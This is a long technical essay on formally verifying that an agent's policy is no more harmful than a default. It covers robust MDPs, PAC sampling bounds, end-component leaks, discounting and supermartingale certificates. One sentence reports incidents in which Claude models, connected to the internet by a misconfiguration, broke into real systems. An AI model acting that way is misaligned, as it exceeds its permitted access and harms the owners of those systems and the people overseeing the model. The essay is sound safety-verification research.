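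The result is an interval MDP, the simplest kind of robust MDP. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) explains that in a robust MDP, an adversary called "nature" chooses the transition probabilities from a set of possibilities. Nature is thus a second scheduler, which picks the probabilities of each next state after the first scheduler picks an action. *Data-Driven Strategy Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Nonlinear Disturbances* (2024) lets nature use the whole history of the run, and shows that fixing both schedulers leaves an ordinary Markov chain.

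#### What happens to the frequency equations?

The frequency equations contain the products x(t, b) · P(t, b, s), and both factors are unknown when the transition probabilities are only estimated. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the subject, therefore does not use the frequencies in this case. But it mainly covers design, where someone chooses a policy that performs well under worst-case transition probabilities. Adding further requirements makes the design problem harder, and *Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models* (2025) attributes the lack of research on that version to its computational difficulty.

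Verification is easier in this respect. The agent's policy is already fixed, and the scheduler and nature are both looking for a violation, so we can treat them as a single adversary. Let f(t, b, s) be the expected number of times that a run takes action b in t and lands in s. If the probability of that transition lies between l and u, then

l · x(t, b) ≤ f(t, b, s) ≤ u · x(t, b)

Σ f(t, b, s) = x(t, b), summing over the next states s

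In the frequency equations, f(t, b, s) replaces the product, so everything is linear again. In the restricted example, the equation for c turns into two inequalities:

0.3 x_A′ + 0.4 x_B ≤ x_c ≤ 0.45 x_A′ + 0.6 x_B

Dividing f(t, b, s) by x(t, b) recovers nature's probabilities, just as dividing x(s, a) by x(s) recovers the scheduler's. (This derivation follows from the frequency equations and isn't in the robust-MDP papers above. It requires that the model have no end components whatever nature chooses.)

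The earlier tests therefore still work, as long as each maximum and minimum also ranges over nature's choices. In the restricted example, the lowest probability of harm after c is 0.45. With that value forced at c, the highest overall probability of harm is 0.4525, so the test correctly does not certify that c always raises the probability of harm.

#### Nature can be too flexible

An interval MDP assumes that nature chooses separately for each state and action, a property called rectangularity. This can cause false alarms.

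Suppose a robot goes to c or d with equal probability, and both lead to the same bridge. The bridge collapses with a fixed but unknown probability between 0.4 and 0.6. Visiting c can't raise the probability of collapse, because every run crosses the same bridge. But if nature's choice can depend on the route, it can choose 0.6 for runs through c and 0.4 for the others. The single-state test for "never raises" then compares m = 0.6 with h = 1/2 · 0.6 + 1/2 · 0.4 = 0.5, and wrongly flags c. In the road example, the scheduler used the same freedom to make the road icy for the policy and dry for the default.

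Treating related unknowns as independent can also substantially lower the guaranteed value in design problems. *Linear Occupancy Homomorphisms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives an example with three unknown quantities, any one of which determines the other two. The best guaranteed value is 0.86 if the analysis takes this relationship into account, and 0.75 if it treats the three as independent.

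### Sampling whole models

A parametric MDP keeps such links. Its transition probabilities are formulas in a few parameters, such as wind strength or the probability that the bridge collapses, and the same parameter can appear in many transitions. An uncertain parametric MDP adds a probability distribution over the parameters.

Ryohei Oura and Yuji Ito use such models in *Probability-Raising Causality for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes with PAC Guarantees*. Their four-step method checks whether a candidate set always raises the probability of harm in the strict sense, which requires each member of the set to raise it separately.

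1. Draw N sets of parameter values independently from the distribution.
2. Put each one into the formulas, which gives an ordinary MDP, and run the single-state test for "always raises" on every state.
3. Count the samples in which every member of the candidate set passes and is reachable without going through another member.
4. Turn the count into a lower bound on the probability that the set would qualify in a newly drawn model.

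In their small example, two parameters p and q determine the transitions. With p = 0.3 and q = 0.6, harm has probability at least 0.6 after a state s2 and probability 1 after a state s3, but at most 0.48 overall. Both states therefore raise the probability of harm under every scheduler that reaches them. If p is greater than q, s1 and s3 raise it, but s2 does not. If p equals q, only s3 does.

If all N samples agree, the bound with confidence β is

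(1 − β)^(1/N)

If the set were a cause in only a fraction t of the distribution, it would be a cause in all N samples with probability t^N. When this is less than 1 − β, we can reject t as too low. In the example, s3 is a cause in all 1,000 samples, so with 99% confidence it is a cause in at least 99.5% of the distribution.

With 100 samples and 99% confidence, the bound is about 0.955 if all the samples agree, but a single disagreement lowers it to about 0.89. Part of this drop occurs because nobody knows in advance how many samples will disagree, so the method uses a stricter confidence level for each possible count.

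#### What the guarantee promises

Such results are called "probably approximately correct", or PAC. "Approximately" means that the claim may fail in a small part of the distribution, here at most 0.5%, and "probably" means that the samples may have been misleading, here with probability at most 1%. Neither number is the probability that s3 is a cause in the specific environment where a robot will work.

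The guarantee requires the samples to be independent and the real environment to come from the same distribution, but nobody has to know the distribution's shape. Badings (2025), in a PhD thesis on robust verification, also stresses that sampling methods for parametric models can work without assuming its shape. We do still need to sample from the right distribution, and it is easy to use the wrong one. Oura and Ito report that p was less than q in 991 of their 1,000 samples, whereas the distribution they describe would give about 776. The bound for s3 applies to whichever distribution produced the samples.

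An attacker doesn't draw from a distribution at all, so the attacker's choices should stay with the scheduler.

#### The path-planning test

Oura and Ito also tested the method on a robot crossing a 10 × 10 grid with three obstacles. The harm is entering a dangerous area. The robot enters it by accident with probability p1, between 0.45 and 0.6, when approaching from below, and with probability p2, between 0.5 and 0.7, when approaching from above. A third parameter sets how reliably the robot moves in the intended direction. All three parameters have uniform distributions.

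The cells that raise the probability of harm lead the robot towards the more dangerous approach, so they depend on whether p1 or p2 is larger. With 100 samples, the method found these cells for both cases. A check of one model with average parameter values found only the cells for p2 > p1, although p1 is larger in about a sixth of the distribution.

A check of the eight most extreme combinations of parameters found both groups, but it doesn't estimate how common each one is. When Oura and Ito required each set to be a cause with a probability above 0.1, their method dropped the causes for p1 > p2, which come in two variants depending on how reliably the robot moves. Dropping them makes sense in a short explanation of what usually goes wrong, but a safety check should keep the rare cases.

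### Learning from single transitions

Sampling whole models requires someone to supply those models. In *Sample-Efficient Learning of Probabilistic Causes for Reachability in Markov Decision Processes*, Oura, Fainekos and colleagues (2026) consider a single MDP with unknown probabilities, where a learner can only try actions and see where they lead. They point out that the standard change to the model, which gives the candidate state a forced action, works badly here for two reasons.

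To set up the forced action, the learner would first have to estimate w_c, the lowest probability of harm from c.

The gap to be detected can also be very small. For a fixed scheduler that reaches c with probability p,

Pr(harm | c) − Pr(harm) = (1 − p) · (Pr(harm | c) − Pr(harm | no visit to c))

If nearly every run visits c, the factor 1 − p is close to 0. Suppose 98% of runs visit c, and harm has probability 0.6 after a visit and 0.1 otherwise. The overall probability of harm is 0.59, so the gap is only 0.01, even though harm is six times as likely after a visit to c as without one.

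Oura and colleagues replace the forced action with restarts. As in the monitoring problems above, a run that doesn't meet the condition goes back to the start, so every run that finishes has met it. The check then needs only two conditional probabilities, and the learner doesn't need any probability of harm in the original model.

Conditional probabilities can be much easier to tell apart. In the example above, the conditional probabilities for runs that visit c and runs that miss it differ by 0.5. By Hoeffding's inequality, 30 runs of each kind are enough to get the order right with 95% confidence in each estimate. Only 2% of runs miss c, so this takes about 1,500 runs in total, compared with about 147,600 for a gap of 0.01.

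Oura and colleagues prove that the new check is correct and bound the number of samples it needs. Their algorithm keeps a lower and an upper estimate of the relevant probabilities and tightens them as it collects data. It labels each state causal, non-causal or undecided, and the user can stop it at any time. In tests on two benchmarks, the algorithm identified the causes quickly and reliably.

A state may stay "undecided" forever if the two probabilities are exactly equal, because more data will narrow the estimates but never separate them.

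### Policies in unknown environments

A deployed agent may face both kinds of uncertainty. A delivery drone, for example, meets different weather each day, and its operator learns about that weather only by watching the drone fly. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2025) gives a single guarantee that covers both kinds.

One method is to sample environments, divide them into two groups, and train a policy on the first group. In each environment of the second group, many runs are recorded and the transition counts are used to build an interval MDP. The policy's worst performance is then calculated over all probabilities within the intervals. The lowest of these results across the second group is the guaranteed performance. The method also bounds the risk, which is the probability that the policy does worse than this in a new environment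 from the same distribution.

For a drone that has to reach a target without hitting an obstacle, the second group contained 300 environments, with up to a million runs in each. The guaranteed probability of success is 0.71, and the true probability in the worst of the 300 environments is 0.711. With 99% confidence, the probability that the policy does worse than the guarantee in a new environment is at most 0.027. In a test on 1,000 new environments, it did worse in 0.3% of them.

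If the 300 environments had been known exactly, Oura and Ito's formula would have given a risk bound of about 0.015, so learning them from data raises the bound by about 0.012. Users can also get a higher performance guarantee by ignoring the worst few environments, but this increases the risk. Ignoring the worst five raises the risk bound to 0.052, and ignoring the worst ten raises it to 0.075.

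The method assumes that we know which transitions are possible, even if we don't know their probabilities. Schnitzer and colleagues mention alternatives that need only a lower bound on the smallest transition probability.

#### Using it for a default comparison

Schnitzer and colleagues certify the performance of one policy and don't compare it with another. But their theorem works for any performance measure that has a reliable lower bound in each environment, so we could measure performance as the probability of harm under the default minus the probability of harm under the policy. We can bound this difference from below by subtracting the policy's highest probability of harm from the default's lowest, both calculated from the same interval MDP.

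If the lower bound is at least 0 in all 300 environments, then with 99% confidence the policy is no more harmful than the default in at least 97.3% of the distribution. This test largely avoids the false alarm in the road example, because both policies face the same sampled weather. The intervals still allow the transition probabilities to differ between the two policies, but by less as the operator records more runs.

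If a pedestrian or an attacker can still make choices within an environment, the scheduler can again choose differently for the two policies, and more data won't prevent that.

### From "always raises" to "never raises"

Both of Oura's papers are about finding states that always raise the probability of harm. A state that the 2026 algorithm labels "non-causal" may still be dangerous, like c in the original running example.

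A guarantee that a state never raises the probability of harm needs the reversed test, h ≥ m, which compares the lowest overall probability of harm in the changed model with the highest probability after the state. With estimates, we need

lower confidence limit of h ≥ upper confidence limit of m

and an undecided state has to count as a failure. A restart-based version of this test would suit learning better, but neither of the two papers provides one.

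Exact ties are a bigger problem here than for "always raises". They occur naturally when a state makes no difference, such as when a robot visits one of two identical rooms. Such a state should pass, but no finite amount of data can prove that it does. The engineer therefore has to allow a tolerance, as before, but now between the confidence limits of m and h.

The sampling argument for parametric models applies here unchanged, because it needs only a pass or fail result for each sampled model. A pass can mean that every candidate state passes the reversed test, so adding candidates doesn't weaken the bound. If 1,000 sampled models all pass, then with 99% confidence no candidate raises the probability of harm in at least 99.5% of the distribution. Reducing the remaining 0.5% to one in a million, at the same confidence, would take about 4.6 million sampled models, all passing.

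*Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) comes closer to the form such a guarantee should take. It defines the problem of learning a certificate for a given policy when the learner can only sample the MDP. The certificate shows that the policy reaches a target with probability 1. To certify "never raises" in the same way, the learner would have to produce an upper bound for m and a lower bound for h that hold for every model consistent with the data and every choice left to the scheduler.

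## What does the no-end-component assumption cost in an open environment?

Baier and colleagues note that without end components, every scheduler reaches a terminal state with probability 1. This keeps the expected frequencies finite, but it also means that the agent's work has to end. If harm is the only terminal state, it occurs with probability 1, whatever the policy.

### Harm becomes certain

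Suppose an agent works through one task after another, and each task causes harm with probability 0.002, compared with 0.001 under the default policy. The loop from one task to the next isn't an end component, because no scheduler can remove the chance of harm. The model already satisfies the assumption, so taking the quotient would change nothing.

With a harm rate of r per task, the probability of harm within n tasks is 1 − (1 − r)^n.

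| Tasks | Harm under the default | Harm under the agent's policy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 18.1% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 86.5% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | over 99.9% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% |

Without a limit on the number of tasks, both probabilities are 1, so the agent passes the default comparison even though it causes harm twice as often.

The tests for candidate states also give the same result for every state, as they would for the blood bank without a time limit. "Never raises" is true of every state in the model, and "always raises" is true of none.

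Letting the user pause makes the test useless in the opposite direction. If the user may permanently stop sending tasks, waiting is an end component, and the quotient gives it a safe exit. In the relational test, the scheduler can then keep sending tasks to the policy, which makes the probability of harm 1, and send none to the default, which makes it 0. Every policy that can cause harm on each task fails, and so does the default when we compare it with itself.

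### Choosing an ending

A modeller can break the tie at 100% by adding a chance that the work ends safely. Let e be the probability, before each task, that the owner retires the agent. Each round then ends safely with probability e, ends in harm with probability (1 − e) · r, and otherwise leads to another round. The probability that the run ends in harm is

(1 − e) · r / (e + (1 − e) · r)

| Chance of retirement before each task | Harm under the default | Harm under the agent's policy | Difference in percentage points |
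|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9% | 1.8% | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 9.0% | 16.5% | 7.5 |
| 0.001 | 50.0% | 66.6% | 16.7 |
| 0.0001 | 90.9% | 95.2% | 4.3 |

The agent now fails the comparison in every row, as it should. But engineers usually allow some tolerance, and then the result depends on e. With a tolerance of five percentage points, they would reject this agent at e = 0.01 and accept it at e = 0.0001, although its behaviour on each task is the same in both cases.

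The choice of e can change which of two policies is safer. Suppose a new policy requires an installation before the first task. The installation causes harm with probability 0.05, and each task after it causes harm with probability 0.001. The default policy needs no installation, but each task causes harm with probability 0.002. If e is 0.1, an agent that never causes harm completes nine tasks on average, and the default is safer, with a total probability of harm of 1.8% compared with 5.8% for the new policy. If e is 0.01, such an agent completes 99 tasks on average, and the new policy is safer, with 13.6% compared with 16.5% for the default.

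An engineer can estimate e for a machine with a known service life. If nobody knows how long the agent will run, e is an artificial ending, and the verdict depends partly on a number the modeller made up. A cautious engineer could repeat the comparison over a wide range of values and accept the policy only if it passes for all of them, a test that the policy with the risky installation would fail.

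### Loops that leak

A set of states is an end component only if the chance of leaving it is exactly zero. In the earlier "wait or go" example, a scheduler that always waits keeps the probability of harm at 0. Now suppose that each wait actually causes harm with probability one in a million. Then no scheduler can avoid harm forever, so the lowest probability of harm is 1 instead of 0. An arbitrarily small estimation error can therefore change the result from 0 to 1, whereas errors in the earlier examples shifted it gradually.

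Overlooking a leak in the default's copy of the model makes the comparison too strict, because it understates the default's harm. The same mistake in the policy's copy is dangerous, because it can let a harmful policy pass. For example, if the modeller believes that a robot's dock is perfectly safe, a policy that always keeps the robot there has a modelled harm probability of 0 and passes against any default. If the dock actually leaks, the robot is certain to cause harm eventually.

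Data can't rule out every leak. If each wait has a one-in-a-million chance of leaking, there is a 37% chance of seeing no leak in a million waits. Three million harmless waits would rule out a leak of that size with 95% confidence, but not a leak of one in a billion, which would also make harm certain if the waiting never ended. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves more generally that no learning algorithm can give PAC guarantees for safety properties, because such properties aren't robust to tiny changes in the transition probabilities.

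#### What a learner has to know in advance

The impossibility disappears if the learner knows the smallest non-zero transition probability, as Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*. If we know that every possible transition has probability at least 0.001, about 3,000 harmless waits show with 95% confidence that the loop is closed.

Some methods instead require a list of the possible transitions, according to the review of earlier work in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023). *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) still requires this list. Its software calculates one of its starting quantities as if every listed transition had probability at least 0.00001, ten times the leak in our example.

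In an open environment, nobody can supply either piece of information with much confidence. *Of Cores* (2019) models a simplified flight in which potentially hazardous bit flips (random errors in a computer's memory) occur with probability 10^−10. Ruling out a hazard with that probability at 95% confidence would take about 30 billion flights in which it never occurred.

Palasamudram and colleagues avoid needing advance knowledge by guessing. At stage k, their algorithm assumes that the smallest non-zero probability is at least 1/2^k, collects enough data for that assumption, and calculates the best policy. From stage 20 onwards the guess is below one in a million, so it allows for the leak in our example. They prove that, with probability 1, only finitely many stages produce a policy that isn't optimal. This is a strong result for a designer but much less useful for a safety certificate,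 because the output doesn't show whether the current guess is small enough yet.

#### Assuming the leak away

*Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) assumes constant support, meaning that nature may change the transition probabilities but not which transitions are possible. Nature therefore can't create or destroy end components, and the worst case changes smoothly with its choices. If we drop the assumption and say only that the leak is between zero and one in a million, the lowest probability of harm could be 0 or 1, so we learn nothing from the analysis.

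The same kind of jump affects measures of how similar two systems are. Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2026), in *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance*, study a standard measure of how differently two states of a Markov chain behave. The distance between two closed loops is 0, but it jumps to 1, the maximum, if one of them gains even a tiny leak to harm. They give a polynomial-time algorithm that decides whether the distance can jump in this way.

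The quotient gives a simpler check for the default comparison. It reruns the test, counting every "stay" exit in the policy's copy as harm and leaving those in the default's copy as safe. If the policy still passes, the verdict doesn't depend on any loop being perfectly closed. The robot in its dock would fail this check unless the default is certain to cause harm, which fairly reflects how much the robot's safety depends on the dock.

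### What the model leaves out

A leak is a missing transition between states the modeller knows about. In an open environment, the agent will also meet situations that aren't in the model.

We can represent missing outcomes by adding a single "unknown" state, provided we can limit the probability of reaching it. A conservative comparison must count this state as harm for the policy and as safe for the default. Suppose the policy causes harm with probability 0.0005 per task and the default with probability 0.001. The table shows the result over 1,000 tasks, where each agent reaches "unknown" with the given probability on each task.

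| Chance of leaving the model per task | Policy, unknown counted as harm | Default, unknown counted as safe | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.4% | 63.2% | pass |
| 0.0001 | 45.1% | 60.7% | pass |
| 0.0005 | 63.2% | 51.8% | fail |

A policy that is twice as safe as the default can therefore tolerate some ignorance about the environment, but only over a limited number of tasks. If the number of tasks is unlimited, any chance of leaving the model raises the policy's worst-case probability of harm to 1.

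Missing actions are harder to handle because they have no probability to bound. If an attacker might have a move that nobody has thought of, the only safe way to represent it is to add an action to every state that leads straight to harm, and then every policy fails verification.

A missing action can also hide an end component. Suppose a user can press "undo" and send an agent back to the start before anything goes wrong, and the modeller has left this button out. The default may then appear to cause harm with probability at least 0.1 when the user could in fact postpone it forever, and a policy could pass against a lower bound that is false. (The reverse can't happen. An extra action never destroys an end component, because the scheduler is free to ignore it.)

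A model can be wrong about the boundary of the whole environment. The AI company Anthropic found this in four incidents described in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The instructions for its Claude models described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration left the models connected, and they broke into real systems.

#### Hidden causes

Partial observation is a subtler problem. Suppose one robot in ten has worn brakes that nobody can see. Robots with worn brakes cause harm on 1% of tasks, and the others never do. In records from new robots, harm occurs on 0.1% of tasks, so a modeller who doesn't know about the brakes builds a single loop with a harm rate of 0.001. In this model, the probability of harm is 63% within 1,000 tasks and 100% in the long run. The true probability is close to 10% in both cases, because nine robots in ten never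 cause harm.

The sound robots are in an end component, but averaging them with the others has removed it from the model. Modelling the brakes as a hidden state restores the end component. The agent may then need to track the probability that its brakes are worn and update it after every stop. This probability can take infinitely many values, so the model may no longer be finite.

#### Models with infinitely many states

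In an infinite model, the absence of end components no longer guarantees that a run ends. Consider an agent that improves with practice, so that its probability of causing harm is 1/4 on the first task, 1/9 on the second, 1/16 on the third, and so on. The number of completed tasks is part of the state, so no state ever recurs and there are no end components. But the agent avoids harm forever with probability

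(1 − 1/4) · (1 − 1/9) · (1 − 1/16) · … = 1/2

If it improved more slowly, with harm probabilities of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, harm would be certain again. Saturation depends on whether the harm probabilities add up to a finite number.

Few real systems improve so reliably. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) proves that, for the systems it considers, a positive chance of staying safe forever requires a "robustly invariant" set, meaning a set of safe states that no possible disturbance can push the system out of. The improving agent has no such set, so the result doesn't extend to every infinite model. A drone may have such a set if gusts are limited in strength, but probably doesn't if they can be arbitrarily strong.

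States described by continuous quantities, such as position and speed, add further difficulties. *Anytime Guarantees for Reachability in Uncountable Markov Decision Processes* (2020) describes end components as an unresolved problem for such models. It also gives an example where the probability of reaching a target jumps between nearby states for reasons unrelated to loops. A robot on the edge of a cliff may still have a good chance of reaching its target, while a robot one small step to the side has none.

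### Other ways to measure harm

The probability that harm ever happens is often 1, so it makes sense to compare a different quantity. The table lists several for the original pair of policies. In the last two rows, the agent keeps working after each harm.

| Measure | Default | Agent's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that harm ever happens | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of harm within 1,000 tasks | 0.632 | 0.865 |
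| Harm discounted at 0.99 per task | 0.090 | 0.165 |
| Harms per task in the long run | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Probability that harm keeps recurring | 1 | 1 |

#### Step limits

A limit on the number of steps removes the need for a quotient and also makes leaks almost harmless. A leak of one in a million per step adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the probability of harm within 1,000 steps.

With a step limit, finding a single maximum or minimum takes little computation, because value iteration needs only one round per step. The frequency equations, however, need a separate copy of each state for every number of steps remaining, so a limit of 1,000 steps could turn the 5,209 states that the blood bank policy reaches into more than five million.

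The check doesn't cover anything that happens after the limit. If a robot's battery catches fire on its 1,001st task, a check over 1,000 tasks won't detect it. The engineer also has to justify the limit, for example by a rule that the agent must go back for inspection after 1,000 tasks.

#### Discounting

Discounting multiplies the weight of a harm by a fixed factor for every step before it happens. With a factor of 0.99, a harm after 500 steps counts 0.7% as much as an immediate one. Discounting is mathematically the same as adding an artificial ending. If the owner retires the agent with probability 0.01 before each task, the probability that it avoids retirement long enough to attempt task k is 0.99^k. That is why the discounted values in the table match the earlier figures of 9.0% and 16.5%.

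The frequency equations need only a small change. Every arrival from an earlier state is multiplied by the factor γ:

x(s) = γ · Σ x(t, b) · P(t, b, s)

with an extra 1 for the start state. Total flow now shrinks at each step, so all the frequencies are finite even if the model has end components. In the "wait or go" example with γ = 0.99, always waiting gives x_wait = 100 instead of infinity.

Discounting can rank policies in the wrong order. Suppose one policy is harmless for 500 steps and then always causes harm, while another causes harm on the first step with probability 0.02 and never afterwards. The discounted harm is about 0.007 for the first policy and 0.02 for the second, so the comparison favours the first policy even though it is certain to cause harm.

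A discount factor closer to 1 would fix this example, but others would still fail. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* proves that no discounted reward can preserve the best policy for reaching a target under all possible transition probabilities. For any fixed factor, the transitions can be slow enough that a policy certain to reach the target scores lower than one that may miss it. The proof also works for safety.

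#### Long-run harm rates

If the agent can continue after a harm, we can compare how often harm happens. Let y(s, a) be the fraction of all steps, in the long run, on which the run takes action a in state s. These fractions satisfy

Σ y(s, a) = Σ y(t, b) · P(t, b, s) for every state s

with the left-hand sum over the actions in s, and they add up to 1 over all states and actions. There is no inflow at the start and no drain, so the flow simply circulates. End components are no obstacle here, because they are where a run spends its time in the long run. The harm rate is a weighted sum of these fractions, and a linear programme can find its highest or lowest value. The agent in our example has a rate of 0.002 against the default's 0.001, and fails.

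If the model has several end components, these equations aren't enough, because they allow a solution in which the robot spends all its time in a depot that no run can reach. A larger linear programme rules this out by adding a second set of variables that describe how runs get from the start to each component.

A long-run rate is unaffected by anything that happens only finitely often. The rate is 0 for a policy that injures a thousand people in its first year and nobody afterwards, and also for a policy whose first harm destroys the agent. This makes it the wrong measure for irreversible catastrophes. We could count every step after the first harm as harmful, and *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* uses this construction to express reachability exactly as a long-run average. But the average then equals the probability that harm ever happens, so it saturates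 again.

#### Harm that keeps recurring

The question of whether harm ever stops falls between asking about a single harm and asking about a rate. Properties about what happens infinitely often are called Büchi properties. A long-run rate can't fully capture them, because harm that occurs on tasks 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on never stops but has a rate of 0.

This measure also saturates when both agents keep causing harm. It is more useful when policies differ in where they end up. Suppose a warehouse robot eventually settles either in a busy aisle, where it keeps bumping into people, or in an empty one. If it settles in the busy aisle with probability 0.3 under the learned policy and 0.2 under the default, the learned policy fails. Bumps before the robot settles don't affect the result.

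Gerlach and colleagues check such comparisons on their modified quotient, which has a separate exit for each combination of targets that a run can keep visiting. To decide whether a component needs an exit for a combination, their software deletes the states of all the other targets and looks for an end component among the remaining states that contains every target in the combination. The general problem is NP-complete, but it takes polynomial time if the number of target sets is fixed, and a comparison of one kind of harm has only one target set.

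Requiring events to recur can make the problem easier than requiring each to happen once. Deciding whether a scheduler can ensure that it reaches each of several targets at least once is PSPACE-hard, but deciding whether it can ensure that it keeps returning to all of them takes polynomial time, because the scheduler doesn't have to remember which targets it has already visited.

Leaks remain a problem for both long-run measures. If a robot in the empty aisle has a one-in-a-million chance per task of drifting into the busy aisle and never returning, it will eventually end up there, so its harm rate and its probability of recurring harm will be those of the busy aisle. Step limits and discounting are less sensitive to such leaks only because they give little or no weight to the distant future. I don't see a way to keep that robustness while still counting the distant future, short of knowing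 exactly which transitions are possible.

### Certificates for infinite models

The ceilings used earlier to prove an upper bound on harm also work with infinitely many states, provided that a formula V gives every state a valid, non-negative ceiling. Such a V is called a supermartingale because it never rises on average.

Suppose a robot is n metres from a cliff edge. On each step the wind pushes it one metre towards the edge with a probability that the scheduler chooses, up to 1/3, and otherwise the robot moves one metre away. Let V(n) = 1/2^n. At the edge V is 1, and in the worst case the average after one step is

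1/3 · 1/2^(n−1) + 2/3 · 1/2^(n+1) = 1/2^n

so V never rises on average. A robot that starts ten metres from the edge falls with probability at most 1/1,024, however long it walks. There is no time limit, no discounting and no artificial ending in this argument, and harm doesn't saturate because the robot tends to drift away from danger.

Comparing the policy with a default also requires a lower bound on the default's probability of harm. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (2025) describes a method that calculates both upper and lower bounds for systems with infinitely many states. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) goes beyond reachability to properties of whole infinite runs, such as "the robot always returns to its charger eventually".

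V is hard to find. Automatic methods usually fix a template, such as a polynomial with unknown coefficients, and search for coefficients that satisfy the conditions. For the robot on the cliff, no single polynomial gives a useful bound. A nonnegative polynomial is either constant, which proves only that the probability is at most 1, or eventually grows with n, so it rises on average as the robot drifts away. Henzinger and colleagues can automate the search if polynomial inequalities describe both the system and its controller, but a large neural network is hard to write in that form.

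*A Hierarchy of Supermartingales for ω-Regular Verification* (2025) introduces a type of certificate that exists for every Markov chain that has the required property with probability 1. Its algorithm searches for a less powerful type, so it may find no certificate even when one of the more powerful type exists.

A certificate also relies on its assumptions about the environment. If the wind can push the robot towards the edge with probability 0.4 instead of 1/3, the probability that it falls after starting ten metres from the edge rises from 0.1% to 1.7%, and if the probability of a push is 1/2, a fall is certain.

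### Revising the model during use

In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) argues that checking a policy once, after training, suits a fixed environment better than an open one. He proposes that an agent keep learning a model of its surroundings while it works, and that a verifier keep checking the policy against the latest model.

His example is a robot that delivers packages in a warehouse. After training mostly in the main corridor, it discovers a shortcut it has rarely used. The learned model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts the robot has never encountered also use it. The verifier should therefore mark the route as uncertified until there is enough data. This handles a missing state by limiting where the certificate applies, without requiring anyone to guess what the state contains.

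If a corridor is blocked, a language model could write a new model of the warehouse in the input language of a model checker. The checker would then test the new model and return any counterexamples. This can show that the new model has the required property, but not that it matches the warehouse. Delgrange wants the system to keep estimating how far the two differ.

One part of the proposal, safe policy improvement, resembles a default comparison. The agent keeps a set of models that all fit its data and adopts a new policy only if the policy does at least as well as a baseline in every model. Delgrange notes that existing versions need a lot of data and don't scale to general environments. Deep reinforcement learning has theorems of this kind, but no practical algorithm yet that uses the learned model to decide how to act.

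Repeated checking also has a saturation problem. If each certificate is wrong with probability 1%, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of 100 is wrong is 63%. We can fix this with fairly little extra data by allowing an error probability of 0.5% for the first certificate, 0.25% for the second, and so on, which keeps the total below 1% however many there are. By Hoeffding's inequality, the data needed for each certificate then grows only linearly with its position in the sequence.

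Tolerances also add up across updates. If each update may raise the probability of harm by one percentage point over the previous version, 20 updates could raise it by 20 points without failing a check. Each check should therefore compare the new policy with the original default, using a model that is up to date for both.
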